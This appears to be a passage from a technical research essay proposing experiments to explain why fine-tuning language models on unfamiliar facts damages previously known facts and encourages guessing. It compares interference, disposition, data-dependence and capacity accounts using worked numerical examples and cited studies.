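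The measure is accuracy on real places that are not in the training data. The highest-scoring country counts as the model's answer, even if "I don't know" scores higher.

| Label | Disposition, strong reading | Interference | Data-dependence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed country | Damage | Damage from name-like places | Damage from both kinds of name | Same small damage from both |
| Country frequencies | Damage | Little lasting damage | Damage from both kinds of name | None |
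| "I don't know" | None | Little lasting damage | Possible damage from both kinds | None |

The data-dependence column follows Ghosal and colleagues' theory. When a single reply fits every invented place, training encourages the model to rely on the wording of the question instead of the name. This applies to both "I don't know" and the country frequencies, unless the known facts in the training data counteract it.

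The damage to old facts from training on name-like places, with the country frequencies as labels, would help tell the explanations apart. If it is nearly as large as with fixed countries, practising unsupported answers is enough to cause it. If it is close to zero, the damage occurs only when the model memorises the new facts. The experimenter should measure the damage after the training loss has levelled off, because overlapping keys could also spread a temporary push towards guessing.

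### A habit limited to one kind of name

Training on Kaplan and colleagues' identifiers may have done little damage because the model learned to guess only about names that begin with "Loc_". Measuring accuracy on real cities can't show whether this happened, but asking the model about identifiers that were not in the training data could.

The model would first learn to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar places, whether they are given as identifiers or as name-like words. It would then train on identifiers with fixed countries, and the experimenter would ask it about new identifiers and new name-like places. If it names a country for the new identifiers but still declines the name-like places, it has learned a habit of guessing that is limited to identifiers, and the small damage from identifiers no longer counts against the disposition account. If it names a country for both, the habit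 is general. If it declines both, it has memorised the training facts without learning to guess.

Studies differ on how far the opposite habit, refusing to answer, spreads beyond the subject it was trained on. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), a tenth of the problems used for reinforcement learning were unanswerable mathematics questions. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 94% of the unanswerable questions in a factual test unrelated to mathematics, up from 1%. Performance on answerable questions generally fell only modestly. A habit learned on one subject can therefore become very general, at least under reinforcement learning.

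*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that refusal spread less widely after fine-tuning. The paper separated wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from wrong answers that don't. Each training set combined 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of wrong answer, now paired with refusals, and 1,000 questions that kept their correct answers. Refusal transferred poorly between the two kinds. Wrong answers that don't draw on associations have internal representations that form a distinct cluster, while the representations of the other wrong answers are too diverse to give the model a common feature to learn from.

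*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the types of fact instead. It trained a GPT-2-sized model to refuse questions about one to six attributes of unknown people, then tested every attribute separately. The refusal training had more effect when each attribute was paired with different people than when the same people were reused across attributes. Experiments on guessing should therefore keep both the number of distinct names and the number of examples constant.

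### Popularity at equal knowledge

To test whether a subject's popularity matters in itself, researchers could train copies of the model on six sets of facts, one for each combination of subject popularity (popular or obscure) and prior knowledge (the model knows the facts well, partly or not at all). All six sets should have the same relations and the same distribution of answers. The researchers would then measure how many held-out known facts each copy forgets, counting popular and obscure subjects separately.

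The SliCK categories are too coarse to ensure that the model knows two facts equally well. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 under every prompt for one fact and 0.99 for another. It gets all ten greedy answers right for both, so both count as HighlyKnown, even though their losses are 0.51 and 0.01. Within this category, popular facts will tend to have higher probabilities, so the experimenter should match facts on the average probability of the right answer.

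The selection also has to exclude obscure places whose names contain the answer, since a model may seem to know them well only because of the name. Questions with several right answers are a problem too, because a change from one right answer to another can look like lost knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only relations with a single or clearly primary answer, such as capitals, and excluded others, such as a person's children.

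If popularity matters only because it reflects how well a model has stored a fact, training on popular and obscure subjects should do equal damage when the model knows the facts about them equally well. The capacity account and the strong reading of the disposition account also predict no difference. The interference account predicts a difference only if popular subjects overlap more with the tested subjects, which the experimenter can measure beforehand. In that case, training on popular subjects should mostly damage the model's knowledge of the tested subjects they resemble.

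Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer model makes a less obvious prediction for unknown facts. Suppose the model doesn't know a famous person's religion, and the person's name supports a wrong religion with strength 4 but doesn't support the target. If the model gives the wrong religion a probability of 0.8, the name's relevance is 0 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.2, and training shifts attention away from it. An obscure name that supports no religion has a relevance of 0.

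Training on unknown facts should then do more harm when their subjects are popular than when they are obscure, even though popular subjects help when the facts are known. An experiment that compares popular with obscure subjects without separating known from unknown facts would average these opposite effects and could miss both.

### The same examples in the opposite order

An experimenter could isolate the effect of order by training one model on unknown facts and then known ones, another on the same facts in the opposite order, and a third on all the facts shuffled together. The learning rate should stay constant so that late examples can change the weights as much as early ones.

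The runs also have to end with the same loss on the training facts. Suppose the model that sees the known facts last keeps 85% of its held-out facts and remembers 70% of the new facts, while the model that sees the new facts last keeps 78% and remembers 95%. The 7-point difference could come from the order or from the extra new facts the second model remembers, since Kaplan and colleagues found that damage rises with the number of new facts a model learns.

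The losses on known and unknown facts have to match separately, because two models can have the same average loss but differ on both. A model with a loss of 0.1 on known facts and 0.9 on unknown ones has the same average as a model with the values reversed. The simplest way to match both losses is to train longer on the unknown facts in the run that ends with known ones, so that the model still remembers enough of the unknown facts at the end.

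This gives the runs different numbers of training steps, but steps seem to matter less than how much the model has learned. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per update, the step at which their transformer's collapse reached its low point varied by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was nearly the same. However, a higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, which is another reason to keep the rate constant.

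The interference account predicts, to a first approximation, that the order of the training facts makes little difference. In the simple associative memory behind that account, the total change is the sum of the changes from each fact, whatever their order. The capacity account predicts no difference, because the model stores the same facts in every run. The disposition and data-dependence accounts predict the best recall when known facts come last.

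The approximation is inexact because each change depends on the errors the model makes at that moment. If order does matter, the experimenter should check which held-out facts benefit. Under the interference account, these should be facts about subjects similar to those in the late examples. Under the disposition account, similarity should make no difference, and under Ghosal and colleagues' theory, the gains should depend on how the question is worded.

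### Sorting the wrong answers

The accounts also differ in which wrong answer a model should give. If it says that Milan is in Greece, Greece may be:

- the commonest answer in the fine-tuning data, which is what a default guess would favor;
- the answer for the new subject most similar to Milan, as the interference account predicts;
- the answer that questions of this type usually have, which a model would fall back on if it ignored the name or had lost the fact.

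The capacity account says nothing specific about the replacement, but the usual answer is a natural candidate.

In ordinary data, the most common answer in the fine-tuning set is often also the answer the model learned to favor in pre-training. An experiment can separate the two by placing half of the invented towns in Greece in one fine-tuning run and half in Norway in another. Errors that switch from Greece to Norway come from the fine-tuning answers, while errors that stay the same, such as "United States" in both runs, come from pre-training.

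Kang and colleagues used this logic when they changed the unfamiliar answers to B and C, but they studied unfamiliar questions. The same test on held-out known facts would show whether a default guess also replaces stored answers.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) shows how to sort errors by possible explanation on a large scale. Eleven pre-trained models were each fine-tuned separately on 70 new relations. Of the 770 resulting models, 757 made at least one error on subjects outside the training data, for a total of 37,571 errors. The possible explanations included that the model gave the most frequent answer in the fine-tuning data, or that it repeated the answer it gave before fine-tuning.

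Several explanations can predict the same wrong answer, so the study uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly, to divide the credit among them. With two explanations, an error that both predict counts half for each. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 40 match only the most common answer, 20 match only the answer for the most similar subject, 10 match both and 30 match neither. The most common answer then accounts for 45% of the errors and the most similar subject for 25%, while 30% remain unexplained.

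Some matches are coincidences. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors and counted the matches again. If 30 errors match the most similar subject before shuffling and 18 match after, only 12 are evidence of a real connection. Shuffling cannot test whether models default to the most common answer, because a model that gives "Greece" 40 times still has 40 "Greece" answers after shuffling. The study instead compared that explanation with a chance level of 1.9%, and it accounted for more than 1.9% of the errors. But these errors concerned relations the models had just learned, so they are not cases of a model losing a known answer.

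The most similar new subject also gives only a rough prediction when there are thousands of new facts. Suppose the closest new town has an overlap of 0.5 with Milan and is in Greece, while 100 others each have an overlap of 0.1 and are in Norway. In the associative memory, the 100 towns together push the answer towards Norway up to 20 times as strongly as the closest town pushes it towards Greece. A better method is to remove the part that all keys share, add up the remaining overlaps for each country, and predict the country with the largest sum.

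Kaplan and colleagues made a similar measurement. They paired new and held-out places that had the same correct country and compared the tokens to which the model gave the highest probability for each. The two lists shared about 45% of their tokens before training, 17% after standard SFT and 36% after self-distillation. The model had evidently come to treat new and held-out places differently, but this measure doesn't show which place's country it gives when it gets a held-out place wrong.

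### Results that would point to several mechanisms

If the model becomes more willing to answer early in training and loses accuracy on forced answers only later, two processes are probably at work. Testing copies of the model saved throughout training would reveal this order, which a single test at the end would miss. The wrong answers should also change, from the most common new answers to the answers for similar subjects. Palit and colleagues saw both kinds of error in their associative memory model.

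Their experiment also shows that one round of training can damage different facts in different ways. Removing the common shift restored the old facts whose answers lay outside the range of the new answers. It barely helped the old facts whose answers lay inside that range, because most of their loss came from changes specific to each fact. In a larger model, an edit that restored one group of lost facts but not another would be similar evidence that training had damaged the two groups differently.

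The experiment with three kinds of label could even estimate how much each mechanism contributes. Suppose the losses on real places are as follows.

| Label | Identifiers | Name-like places |
|---|---|---|
| Country frequencies | 3 points | 8 points |
| Fixed country | 3 points | 30 points |

If the effects are additive, 3 points come from a general habit of guessing, 5 from a guessing habit that spreads only between similar names, and the other 22 from memorising facts about places with similar names. The 5 points would count toward both explanations, because the model has learned to guess and the habit spreads to real towns through their overlap with invented ones.
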